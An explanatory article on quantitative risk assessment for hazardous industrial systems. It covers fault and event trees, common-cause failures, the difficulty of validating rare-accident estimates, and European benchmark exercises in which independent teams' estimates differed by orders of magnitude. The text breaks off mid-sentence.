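# Maturity models for reviewing quantitative risk assessments, and the evidence on whether such assessments are fit for purpose

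## What a quantitative risk assessment is and what is claimed for it

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) is a safety analysis that estimates numerically how likely a system is to harm people and how bad the harm would be. Engineers use it for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, offshore platforms, railways, aircraft and spacecraft, mostly to study accidents that happen too rarely for their frequency to be estimated by counting them. The nuclear and space industries call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Its best-known tool, the fault tree, dates from the 1960s, when engineers used it on the Minuteman missile and the Boeing 747. In 1975, the WASH-1400 reactor study was the first to apply QRA to a whole large technology.

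People usually assess risk in words. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives two reasons for using numbers instead. Words like "small" and "serious" don't give a consistent way to compare risks. Verbal assessments also tend to miss dependencies, where one failure makes another more likely, so the real chance of disaster can be far higher than assumed.

Rae, Alexander and McDermid, then at the University of York, argued in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014) that quantitative risk assessment (QRA) lacks adequate evidence of being fit for purpose. They think QRA done well probably helps people design safer systems, so they did not want to abolish it. They proposed a maturity model, a scale of ordered levels in which an assessment reaches a higher level only if it is free of the faults that define the levels below.

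### Risk as the answer to three questions

A vessel of chemicals heating out of control is a hazard: a state of a system that can cause harm without anything else having to go wrong. Risk adds how likely the harm is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined it as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events gives one triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

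$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

They preferred this to the common formula "probability times consequence", which treats one death every year and a thousand deaths once every thousand years as the same risk. They argued that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to convey risk, and wanted a curve showing, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much. Since nobody knows the true curve, they proposed a family of curves, so that an analyst could say, for example, "I am 90% confident that the frequency is no higher than this."

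The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) teaches the same three questions and adds a fourth about how confident we are in the answers. In practice, though, much attention goes to one figure, the estimated frequency of the accident under study, which is called the top event.

### A small example with numbers

An event tree is a diagram that follows an initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard. In an imaginary chemical reactor, the initiating event is a cooling failure, which happens about once a year and makes the contents overheat. The reactor has two safeguards. An emergency system pumps cold water around the vessel, and if that does not work, a quench system floods the vessel itself from a separate supply. The event tree therefore has three paths: emergency cooling works; emergency cooling fails but the quench works; or both fail and the vessel bursts.

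Suppose tests show that the quench fails 1 time in 100. Nobody has comparable records for the emergency cooling as a whole, so the analysts draw a fault tree. It starts from the unwanted event and works down through AND and OR gates to component failures and human errors whose probabilities they can estimate. The upper gate is an OR, because emergency cooling fails if its water tank or its pumping fails. The lower gate is an AND, because either of the two pumps is enough, so pumping fails only if both pump A and pump B fail.

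The component figures can come from NRC's *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2016), a training course. One of its exercises gives a tank a failure probability of 0.00001. Another has pumps that failed to start 47 times in about 15,667 attempts, or 0.003 per attempt. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the failures are independent, and at an OR gate they very nearly add if they are small:

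- both pumps fail: 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009
- emergency cooling fails: 0.00001 + 0.000009 = 0.000019
- vessel bursts: 1 per year × 0.000019 × 0.01 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per year

That is about once in five million years, and it is wrong. In the NRC exercise, 10 of the 47 pump failures were common-cause failures, in which one shared cause, such as a design defect or a maintenance error, disables several components together. Multiplying the separate probabilities ignores this. The usual repair is to set aside a fraction of each pump's failures as shared, here 10/47 or about 0.21, which gives a probability of 0.21 × 0.003 = 0.00063 that both pumps fail together. This one term is 70 times larger than the product it joins. Emergency cooling now fails with probability 0.000649, and the answer to the three questions looks like this:

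| What happens | How often, per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | about 1 | none |
| Emergency cooling fails, quench works | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | a ruined batch |
| Both fail | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | the vessel bursts and may kill workers |

The calculated frequency of the accident has risen from once in five million years to once in about 150,000. If the law allowed one such accident per million years, the plant would pass on the first calculation and fail on the second, even though the plant itself had not changed. The layout matters as much as the data. If the quench turned out to draw on the same tank as the emergency cooling, a tank failure would disable both safeguards at once, and the calculated frequency would rise again, to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in about 60,000 years.

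A real assessment repeats this for many scenarios. For a reactor, NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes how analysts build event trees for the initiating events and fault trees for the safety systems, then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core. Later stages estimate how much radioactivity escapes and whom it harms.

Paté-Cornell lists the inputs to a quantitative risk assessment as operating records, data on similar equipment elsewhere, tests, engineering models and expert opinion, and calls expert opinion both essential and controversial. Some of the resulting uncertainty is due to chance, as with the roll of a fair die. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, such as not being sure that the die is fair or that the model is right.

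The table also leaves out scenarios nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency from the fact that none has happened yet. This puts a number on the unknown scenarios, but a few thousand plant-years without one cannot, on their own, support a figure as low as one in a million per year.

### The eight processes of an assessment

The arithmetic is only part of the work. Rae and colleagues drew on nuclear, rail and air traffic standards, and on a reference manual on scientific evidence, to describe a typical assessment as eight processes:

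- **Provide resources:** find competent people, choose the participants and the tools.
- **Establish context:** fix the scope, the boundary of the system and the criteria for judging the result.
- **Identify dangerous outcomes:** choose a method for finding them and settle which events and states matter.
- **Build models:** choose a type of model, build it for this particular system and check that it behaves as the system does.
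- **Estimate risk:** select data, judge their quality, run the model and describe the result with its uncertainties.
- **Evaluate risk:** set out the decision and pick the preferred option.
- **Plan actions:** make the assumptions come true, monitor the estimates, reduce uncertainty and schedule updates.
- **Communicate results:** record what the analysts did, the risk that remains and the limits of the study.

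The order is loose, and much of the work runs in parallel, but a complete assessment needs all eight done correctly. The worked example covered little more than modelling and estimation. A team could get both right and still produce a misleading assessment, for example by leaving maintenance shutdowns out of the scope without saying so.

### What people use the results for, and what that assumes

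No standard or textbook sets out everything a QRA must achieve, so Rae and colleagues inferred it from a collection of real risk assessment reports. They noted the purpose stated in each report and asked what would have to be true of QRA for that use to make sense. They arrived at three claims, from strongest to weakest.

The *accuracy claim* is that the total risk figure is close enough to the truth to support decisions such as comparison with a safety target. The *cost-effective usefulness claim* is that quantified assessment improves safety measurably more than similar work done without numbers. The *usefulness claim* is only that quantified assessment does some good, not necessarily more than the alternatives. It is a fallback, and none of the eight identified uses depends on it.

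| Use of the assessment | Claim it depends on |
|---|---|
| Classifying a risk, usually in order to regulate a substance or technology | Accuracy |
| Responding to public concern | Accuracy |
| Comparing risk with a set target | Accuracy |
| Accepting or refusing a risk as public policy | Accuracy |
| Choosing between competing designs | Accuracy and cost-effective usefulness |
| Finding ways to improve a design | Cost-effective usefulness |
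| Trading risk off against other concerns | Cost-effective usefulness |
| Tracking changes in risk over time | Cost-effective usefulness |

The imaginary plant shows why choosing between designs is entered twice, because only some errors in the totals affect the comparison. Suppose the choice is between two identical pumps and two pumps of different makes. If the analysts have misjudged how often normal cooling fails, both totals shift by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. If they have misjudged how often pumps of different makes fail together, the ranking may be wrong.

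Whether a QRA is "fit for purpose" therefore depends on what it is used for. If it is used to show that a system meets a target, its error must be smaller than the margin between the estimate and the target. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that must be shown to have a dangerous fault less than once per million flight hours (1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour). If the estimate is 8 × 10⁻⁷, the error has to be smaller than 2 × 10⁻⁷, or the assessment could pass an unsafe system. The NRC sets a comparable limit for reactors, where serious core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Only evidence about the accuracy of the estimate can show that a QRA is good enough for this use.

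An assessment can be useful to a design team even if its total is inaccurate. The engineers at the imaginary plant learned that shared pump failures far outweigh every other cause of failure in the emergency cooling, and buying pumps from two manufacturers is sensible advice even if the accident frequency is off by a factor of a hundred. Rae and colleagues accept that several assessments of one system could disagree wildly about the total and each still teach the designers something. The claim of cost-effective usefulness is harder to test because it depends on a comparison with other methods. A careful engineer with the drawings and no probabilities might have spotted the pump problem just as cheaply. *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* (Rae, McDermid and Alexander, 2012) found no evidence that any benefits of QRA come from the numbers rather than from looking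 systematically for sources of risk. Settling the question would require measuring what the analysis with numbers achieves, what it costs, and what the rival method would have achieved for the same money.

The usefulness claim requires only a plausible way in which the analysis helps, such as giving engineers from different disciplines a common picture of the system. Meeting that low standard does not justify much, because QRA is slow and expensive, and a technique with a poor return can leave a safety programme worse off by using up its budget.

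Rae and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the accuracy claim is false, the cost-effective usefulness claim is neither proved nor refuted, and the usefulness claim is plausible but little help. One can object that holding QRA to the accuracy claim is unfair, since hardly anyone decides by the number alone. Engineers also review the design, check it against standards and look at operating experience. Rae and colleagues grant this, but add that other methods can make up for a weakness only if the people using them can see it, which seems right. For example, if an assessment leaves out software failures, its readers need to be told so that someone else knows to examine the software.

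### Good and bad assessments

Defenders of QRA often concede the flaws and blame them on bad practice. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, holds that nobody should use results in a decision until independent experts have reviewed them, and doubts that some notoriously optimistic old estimates for the space shuttle ever had such a review. Incompetent work does not discredit a method, but a bad QRA is harder to detect than a badly built bridge, which eventually sags. A bad QRA can look much like a good one because the accident it describes will probably not happen either way. Blaming bad practice also risks being circular if the only sign of a bad assessment is that it later turned out to be wrong.

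Because the result is hard to check directly, trust in it has to rest on what Rae and colleagues call a process claim, the argument that a figure deserves belief because of how the analysts produced it. Published standards help, but experts must still judge whether a particular study meets them, and Rae and colleagues describe telling good QRA from bad as "itself a black art". The defence of QRA therefore depends on reviewers being able to recognise a bad assessment before an accident happens.

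## Why estimates of rare accidents are hard to check: the theoretical arguments

For the accidents that QRA mostly deals with, waiting to see whether a prediction comes true yields almost no information about its accuracy, as a short calculation shows.

### What an accident-free record can show

Suppose accidents strike a plant independently, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in *t* years is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, the Poisson formula for a count of zero. Two analysts disagree about the plant. One puts the rate at one in a million per year, the other at one in a thousand. The plant runs for forty years and nothing happens. The two analysts would have given that outcome these probabilities:

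$$e^{-40 \times 0.000001} = 0.99996 \qquad\qquad e^{-40 \times 0.001} = 0.961$$

Forty years without an accident give neither analyst much reason to change their mind. Their rates differ by a factor of a thousand, but the record is only 1.04 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. Someone who first thought the two analysts equally likely to be right would now put the odds at 51 to 49 in favour of the lower rate. Rae and colleagues call forty such years "negligible evidence" that a one-in-a-million estimate was correct.

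At the imaginary chemical plant, overlooking the shared pump failures made the calculated accident frequency 34 times too low. The probability of forty years without an accident is 0.99999 with the wrong frequency and 0.9997 with the corrected one, so the owners would almost certainly never learn of the mistake from their accident record.

To support the claim that a rate is below λ with 95% confidence, the clean record has to be so long that a rate of λ would have produced at least one accident with probability 0.95. Setting $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$ gives

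$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For a frequency of one in a million per year, that means three million accident-free years. For the NRC's limit on serious core damage, once in 10,000 years, it means 30,000 accident-free reactor-years. A fleet of 400 reactors would take 75 years to accumulate them, and the calculation would have to treat all 400 as identical.

An accident is far more informative than the absence of one, because a single accident in the forty years is nearly a thousand times more probable at the higher rate than at the lower one. One accident can therefore be enough to discredit a very low estimate, but confirming such an estimate would take too many years without an accident to be practical.

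Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, accept that experimental validation of such risks is "virtually impossible", but they describe a partial solution. Over 20 or 30 years, engineers record how often an initiating event occurs and whether each episode ends in no damage, an automatic shutdown, a small leak or a fire. These near misses provide data for the earlier branches of an event tree. One plant produces few of them, so analysts first use data from the whole industry to estimate how much the rates vary between plants, and then update that estimate with the plant's own counts. They use the observed branches to estimate the frequency of a disaster that nobody has seen.

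This tests the parts of the tree that ordinary operation exercises. At the imaginary plant, normal cooling fails about once a year, so forty years give about forty chances to see whether the emergency cooling starts. But across a hundred such plants running for forty years, the emergency cooling would fail only two or three times. That is far too few to show whether the quench still works 99 times in 100 after the emergency cooling has failed, an assumption on which the calculated accident frequency depends.

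### How precise an estimate has to be

An estimate that nobody can verify might still be good enough if its error is smaller than the gap between it and the target. The aircraft system in the first section had an estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous faults per flight hour against a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁶. The true rate had to be only slightly more than 1.25 times the estimate for the system to exceed the limit.

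Rae and colleagues also use the example of NUREG-1150, an NRC study of five reactors. They give its target as a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year of an "individual early fatality", and the estimate for two of the reactors, using 95% confidence intervals, as 5 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate would have to be more than ten times too low for either reactor to miss the target.

Aircraft fleets build up operating hours much faster than reactors do, so experience could in principle be used to check the aircraft estimate. But if the true rate were exactly 8 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, it would take about 70 million flight hours to show with 95% confidence that it was below 1 × 10⁻⁶, and the fleet would have about 56 dangerous faults in that time.

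WASH-1400 gave some event frequencies as 9 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor per year, though it did not compare any results with a threshold. Rae and colleagues read that figure as an implied claim to measure risk that precisely. This may be a little harsh, since engineers often carry a digit through a calculation without meaning much by it. Rae and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a quantified risk should be a distribution. If an analyst reports a leak probability of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year, with 95% confidence that it is below 1 × 10⁻⁵, the reader can at least compare the upper bound with the target.

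Estimates far below the target need less precision. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ against a limit of 10⁻⁶ can be several hundred times too low and still lead to the right decision, so designers could protect themselves by aiming for a wide margin. But even a factor of several hundred may be too small, because independent teams assessing the same installation have often differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The lower an estimate is, the more easily a mistake in the analysis outweighs it.

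### Reliability and validity

Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, remark that researchers have given the validity of QRA much less attention than its wide use would suggest. The main theoretical treatment is by Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, who asked whether risk analysis meets two requirements of scientific quality. Reliability is the consistency of the measuring instrument, which here includes the analysts as well as their methods. Validity is success in measuring what one set out to measure. Aven and Heide divided these into narrower criteria, and three of them bear directly on whether anyone can check a QRA:

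- **R2:** the same method gives very similar results when different people apply it, or when people apply it at different times.
- **V1:** the risk numbers are accurate compared with the underlying true risk.
- **V2:** the probabilities adequately describe the assessor's uncertainty about the unknown quantities.

A method can meet R2 but fail V1, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms light, but it can't meet V1 and fail R2. If two teams using one method put the same accident at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ per year, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 30 or more, whatever the true risk is. Comparing teams can therefore refute a claim of accuracy even though nobody knows the true risk. Agreement between the teams would prove much less, because they might share a mistake.

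Whether an analysis can meet V1 depends on what the analyst means by a probability. In the traditional relative-frequency approach, the analyst assumes that a true accident rate exists and tries to estimate it from data. V1 is meaningful here, but Rae and colleagues report that Aven and Heide concluded such analyses are unlikely to meet it in practice. In the probability-of-frequency approach, the analyst also assumes a true rate but adds a distribution for their belief about it, as in Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves. Aven and Heide found that this approach definitely fails V1. This makes sense because the result is a spread of belief about the rate, while V1 requires a number close to the rate itself.

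In a fully Bayesian analysis, probability means degree of belief. There is no true risk for the number to match, so V2 is the natural test. V2 is easier to pass but gives less assurance to somebody living near the plant. An engineer convinced that two pumps never fail together could report that belief perfectly and still be out by a factor of 34. Rosqvist's reply to Aven and Heide, *On the validation of risk analysis*, emphasises the expert's mental model when assessing probabilities. That seems the right place to look, since the engineer's mistake is in their mental model of the system.

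Aven (2020), in *Bayesian analysis*, raises issues with the approach, including how much knowledge supports a probability. The pump failure probability of 0.003 in the first section came from more than 15,000 recorded attempts to start a pump, but an expert's guess of 0.003 would look the same in the fault tree.

Aven (2012) found that the reliability and validity criteria for quantitative risk assessment are "not in general satisfied", though some assessments meet them under certain conditions, depending on their aim. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) likewise says that science may be unable to predict rare events when the uncertainties are very large, and suggests using other criteria to judge an assessment that describes knowledge and lack of knowledge. Rae and colleagues, who judge QRA as an engineering method, skip V2 and consider usefulness once V1 fails, but that does not help a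 regulator who compares the total with a legal limit.

### Is there a true risk to measure?

These criteria reflect a disagreement about what a risk estimate refers to. Goerlandt and Montewka (2015), in *Maritime transportation risk analysis*, describe the main positions. Realists think risk is a physical attribute of a system, so analysts try to measure it accurately, and their estimate can then drive the decision. Constructivists think people attribute risk to a system, so an assessment reflects what the experts who made it think, and managers should weigh it with other considerations. Proceduralists want scientists, policy makers and the people exposed to the risk to work out a shared description of it.

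Goerlandt and Montewka classified 58 analyses of shipping accidents from 1970 to 2014 and found that realist approaches, which treat risk as a physical quantity to be measured, dominated. They had to interpret the analyses to classify them, because few stated their foundations. They also found that very few accounted systematically for uncertainty, although anyone who claims to measure a physical quantity should report a margin of error.

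Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) point out that measuring the length of an object is different from measuring a person's lack of knowledge. Watson (1994), in *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*, argued that treating the probabilities as physical properties of an installation is inconsistent with every standard philosophical theory of probability. The frequency theory, for example, defines a probability as the share of cases in an endless series of repetitions, but a particular reactor, with its own staff and history, runs only once. Watson granted that the physical reading is convenient for comparing plants with standards, but proposed using subjective probability and treating the assessment as "a tool for argument, rather than an objective representation of truth".

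Yellman and Murray (1995), in *Comment on 'The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis'*, called Watson's proposal an overreaction to the subjectivity in any complex analysis. They thought he had given up on relative frequency too quickly, and that the proposal could lead people to believe the results are meaningless. They particularly disliked the suggestion, which they attributed to him, that rival parties might commission competing assessments to argue for different messages. In their view, an assessment "should always be a search for truth". Watson (1995), in *Response to Yellman & Murray's comment*, denied both that his argument makes the results meaningless and that relative frequency is the only satisfactory theory.

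Both sides have a point. Lawyers argue for clients, but scientists argue too, and their arguments can be a search for truth. Watson's reading suits the situation in one respect, because a reviewer can examine the premises and steps of an argument even though nobody can check the result against reality. It fits badly with comparing a total with a target, because the target is a limit on how often people may actually die. If 1,000 plants run for 1,000 years each, some number of accidents will occur, whatever anyone believed about the plants beforehand.

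### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

If an assessment is an argument, it can fail as arguments do, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the proposition that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report can give only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure. The probability that matters for the decision is

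$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

where ¬*A* means that the argument is unsound. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe has only one chance in a thousand of happening:

$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

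The answer is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. But the answer depends heavily on the inputs. The first row below is their example, and each other row changes one number.

| Reported probability | Chance that the argument is flawed | Probability of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
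| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Ord and colleagues start their estimate of the chance of a flaw with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but under one statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. Biomedical papers are an imperfect guide to reactor studies, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that error rates differ between fields.

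They also divide failures into three kinds. The calculation may contain a slip, like the mismatch of imperial and metric units that caused NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999. The model may leave something out. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers ignored a reaction of lithium-7 and got 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Or the background theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. Analysts who calculate uncertainty ranges by varying only the input data will miss all three kinds of failure.

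The main test case was particle physics. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. A safety analysis used about 30 steps to put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is far larger than the estimate itself. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the analysis in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The analysis relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived bombardment by cosmic rays, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

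Their corrected analysis put the risk *lower*, below 10⁻¹² per year. The episode supports the claim that experts miss flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so a high chance of a flaw does not by itself imply a high risk. The method's main weakness is P(*X* | ¬*A*), about which Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea".

They point out that a reported probability of one in a billion has almost no room below it, so doubt about the argument behind it can't lower the figure as much as raise it. Another objection is that no assessment could ever satisfy a critic who can always suspect another flaw. They reply that independent arguments reduce the doubt. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva gave reasons why black holes would evaporate, then reasons why they would be harmless even if they didn't, and then evidence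 from dense stars in case both of those arguments failed. This is a good reply as long as the arguments don't share a premise, which is the same condition the two pumps had to meet.

Even so, a very small total probability is hard to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist involved in the LHC safety work spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure can only be the probability of disaster if the physics is right.

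Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil looks equally dangerous, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

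The need for rough guesses is not a decisive objection either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public decisions about risk, argues that managers can't avoid imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. But a formal method for producing those guesses may not help much. Pasman and Rogers describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, and found a case for each technique in which it gave an implausible answer.

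Most industrial assessments deal with less extreme numbers than the collider reports, and their industries have some operating history, which helps to bound the unknown term. Suppose plants of one type have run for 3,000 plant-years without the accident in question. By the earlier formula, that record supports a rate below one in a thousand per year, but no stronger claim. If the QRA turns out to be unsound, one in a thousand may be the lowest upper limit available. An overall figure near one in a million is therefore credible only if the chance of a serious flaw in the QRA is no more than about one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues think the most effective way to remove such flaws is to have others reproduce the work independently.

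## Independent teams assessing the same installation

An estimate of a very rare accident can't be checked against experience, but a second team can repeat the estimate independently. In a benchmark exercise, several teams assess one installation and compare their results. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated three such exercises on chemical plants between 1988 and 2007, and Rae and colleagues rely mainly on these exercises to reject the accuracy claim. In their summary, estimates commonly differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and by as much as a factor of a million. The original reports contain differences that large, but for particular accidents rather than for the total risk.

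### The three exercises

Amendola, Contini and Ziomas (1992) reported the first exercise, in which eleven teams assessed the same plant between 1988 and 1990. According to a plan in CORDIS, the European Union's register of research projects, the plant was an ammonia store with a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage. The consultancy Technica planned to run its own software twice, once quickly on default settings and once with data prepared by hand. Another CORDIS entry describes a team of nuclear safety specialists from the inspection company Vinçotte and safety staff from the chemical company Solvay. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the final results differed very widely, but that the causes could not be traced in enough detail from the exercise.

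The ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) set out to find those causes. Its seven teams came from a consultancy, a safety regulator, a university and four research institutes, in six countries. They assessed an ammonia store with the same main parts as the first one. All the teams received the same documents, visited the site once and saw the answers to each other's questions. Each team then chose its own methods, failure data and software. Six teams calculated frequencies, and the seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident could happen. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the results for eleven accidents that the coordinators had asked every team to assess.

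In the third exercise, described in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) and a later journal paper (Fabbri and Contini, 2009), up to ten reviewers worked from an existing assessment instead of producing their own. The assessment covered a food factory that unloads sulphur dioxide from railway wagons and stores ethanol. The reviewers came from countries that had just joined the European Union or were about to, and many worked for the authorities that inspect such plants. They all started from the same fault trees and used the same program to calculate the total risk, but they could add or remove accidents and change the frequencies, the duration of leaks and the formulas for harm.

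### One accident, many frequencies

The table shows the lowest and highest frequencies that the ASSURANCE teams calculated for six of the eleven accidents. The last column comes from a second round, in which the coordinators told every team how long each pipe was, how many hours a year it was in use and how many deliveries to assume.

| Accident | First-round estimates, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ lowest, second round |
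|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 3,100 |
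| One of the ten pressurised tanks bursts | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 33 |

Across all eleven accidents, the median ratio was about 150 in the first round and 44 in the second. The ratio was above 1,000 for four accidents in the first round and two in the second, so "common" fairly describes differences above three orders of magnitude in the first round but is too strong for the second.

The 10-inch pipe shows how two teams could be thousands of times apart while agreeing about how often pipes break. One assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Another assumed 800 metres in constant use. Multiplying length, failure rate per metre and share of the year gives:

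- first team: 100 × (1.0 × 10⁻⁷) × 20/8,760 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year
- second team: 800 × (8.8 × 10⁻⁸) × 1 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The results differ by a factor of about 3,500, though the failure rates are almost the same. Once the coordinators fixed the length at 10 metres and the use at 8,000 hours a year, the two teams calculated 9 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁷. Lauridsen and colleagues regard such disagreement as partly due to the exercise itself, because the teams had little contact with the plant's staff and the accident descriptions were ambiguous. That is reasonable, but the second round also gave the teams facts that real analysts have to find themselves. The spread in ordinary practice may lie between those of the two rounds.

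Better information about the plant narrowed the spread of estimates much less for the truck unloading arm. One team had split this accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published data existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the ratio falls from 14,000 to 40. But a truck that moves off too early can break the arm, and the comparison can't show whether the team that tried to include this cause was further from the truth than the others.

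In Lauridsen and colleagues' own figures, the spread for the truck's tank grew from 150 to 3,100 between the rounds, because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. This contradicts their statement that the second round left differences of one or two orders of magnitude for everything except the truck arm.

### From a leak to a death

The teams also had to work out how much ammonia would escape, how far the cloud would spread and whom it would kill. They had all found the most important accidents, so missing scenarios had little effect on the calculated risk outside the plant. Differences in how they defined the scenarios had a much larger effect. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one assumed that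 40% of the roof gave way. The teams' estimates of the distance at which the cloud could still kill 1% of the people exposed for half an hour ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk.

Some of the disagreement came from gaps in scientific knowledge. If a ship's tank breaks and spills refrigerated ammonia onto water, part of it dissolves and part evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%, and their estimates of the lethal distance in the worst weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. More often, the knowledge was adequate but the analysts made different choices, such as whether to treat the cloud as heavier than air. Lauridsen and colleagues call the spread from such choices "operational" uncertainty.

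Newer comparisons also show that results vary. In *Reliability of Quantitative risk analysis through an industrial case study*, Attia and Sinha applied one widely used risk model to an offshore gas platform. The toxic consequences changed more than 31-fold depending on the criterion they used to classify a release as continuous or instantaneous. In *Exploring discrepancies between consequence analysis software*, Saturnino, Àgueda and colleagues (2025) examine the differences between the programs that analysts use to model consequences.

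Predictions of how gas spreads can also be checked against measurements from trials in which ammonia was released on purpose. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes an exercise from 2021 to 2024 in which 21 groups from North America and Europe modelled field trials from the 1980s and 1990s. At a given distance downwind, the predictions spread over as much as one or two orders of magnitude around the measured concentrations. Groups that used the same model usually got different answers. Yet most of the models, given suitable inputs, agreed with the measurements well enough to meet the usual standards. This suggests that the results can depend as much on the person running the model as on the model itself.

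The last step converts exposure into deaths. When Fabbri and colleagues asked which published danger limits for sulphur dioxide were acceptable, four reviewers chose 3 parts per million and five chose 100. The reviewers also disagreed about the formulas that give the probability of death from a dose. In discussion they agreed that any of the formulas would do for a safety report, and that people often pick one because it is freely available. The choice of formula affected the calculated risk more than the frequencies did, except for the worst accident.

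Authorities use the combined result to decide where people may build. Five ASSURANCE teams produced comparable maps of the area where someone present all year would have at least a given annual chance of being killed by the plant. For a chance of one in 100,000, the average radius of that area ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. For one in a million, the Dutch limit for new plants, it ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, which makes the largest restricted area about four times the smallest. The teams disagreed far less about this second radius than about the truck arm, probably because the risk falls so steeply with distance that a large error in frequency moves the boundary only a little.

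### Where the six orders of magnitude come from

The largest disagreement arose over a collision at the food factory. A wagon holding 54 tonnes of sulphur dioxide bursts while workers are exchanging it for another. In the fault tree, three things must happen together: a barrier stays open, the driver goes too fast and nobody has pulled the old wagon out. With ten exchanges a year, the original assessment gave

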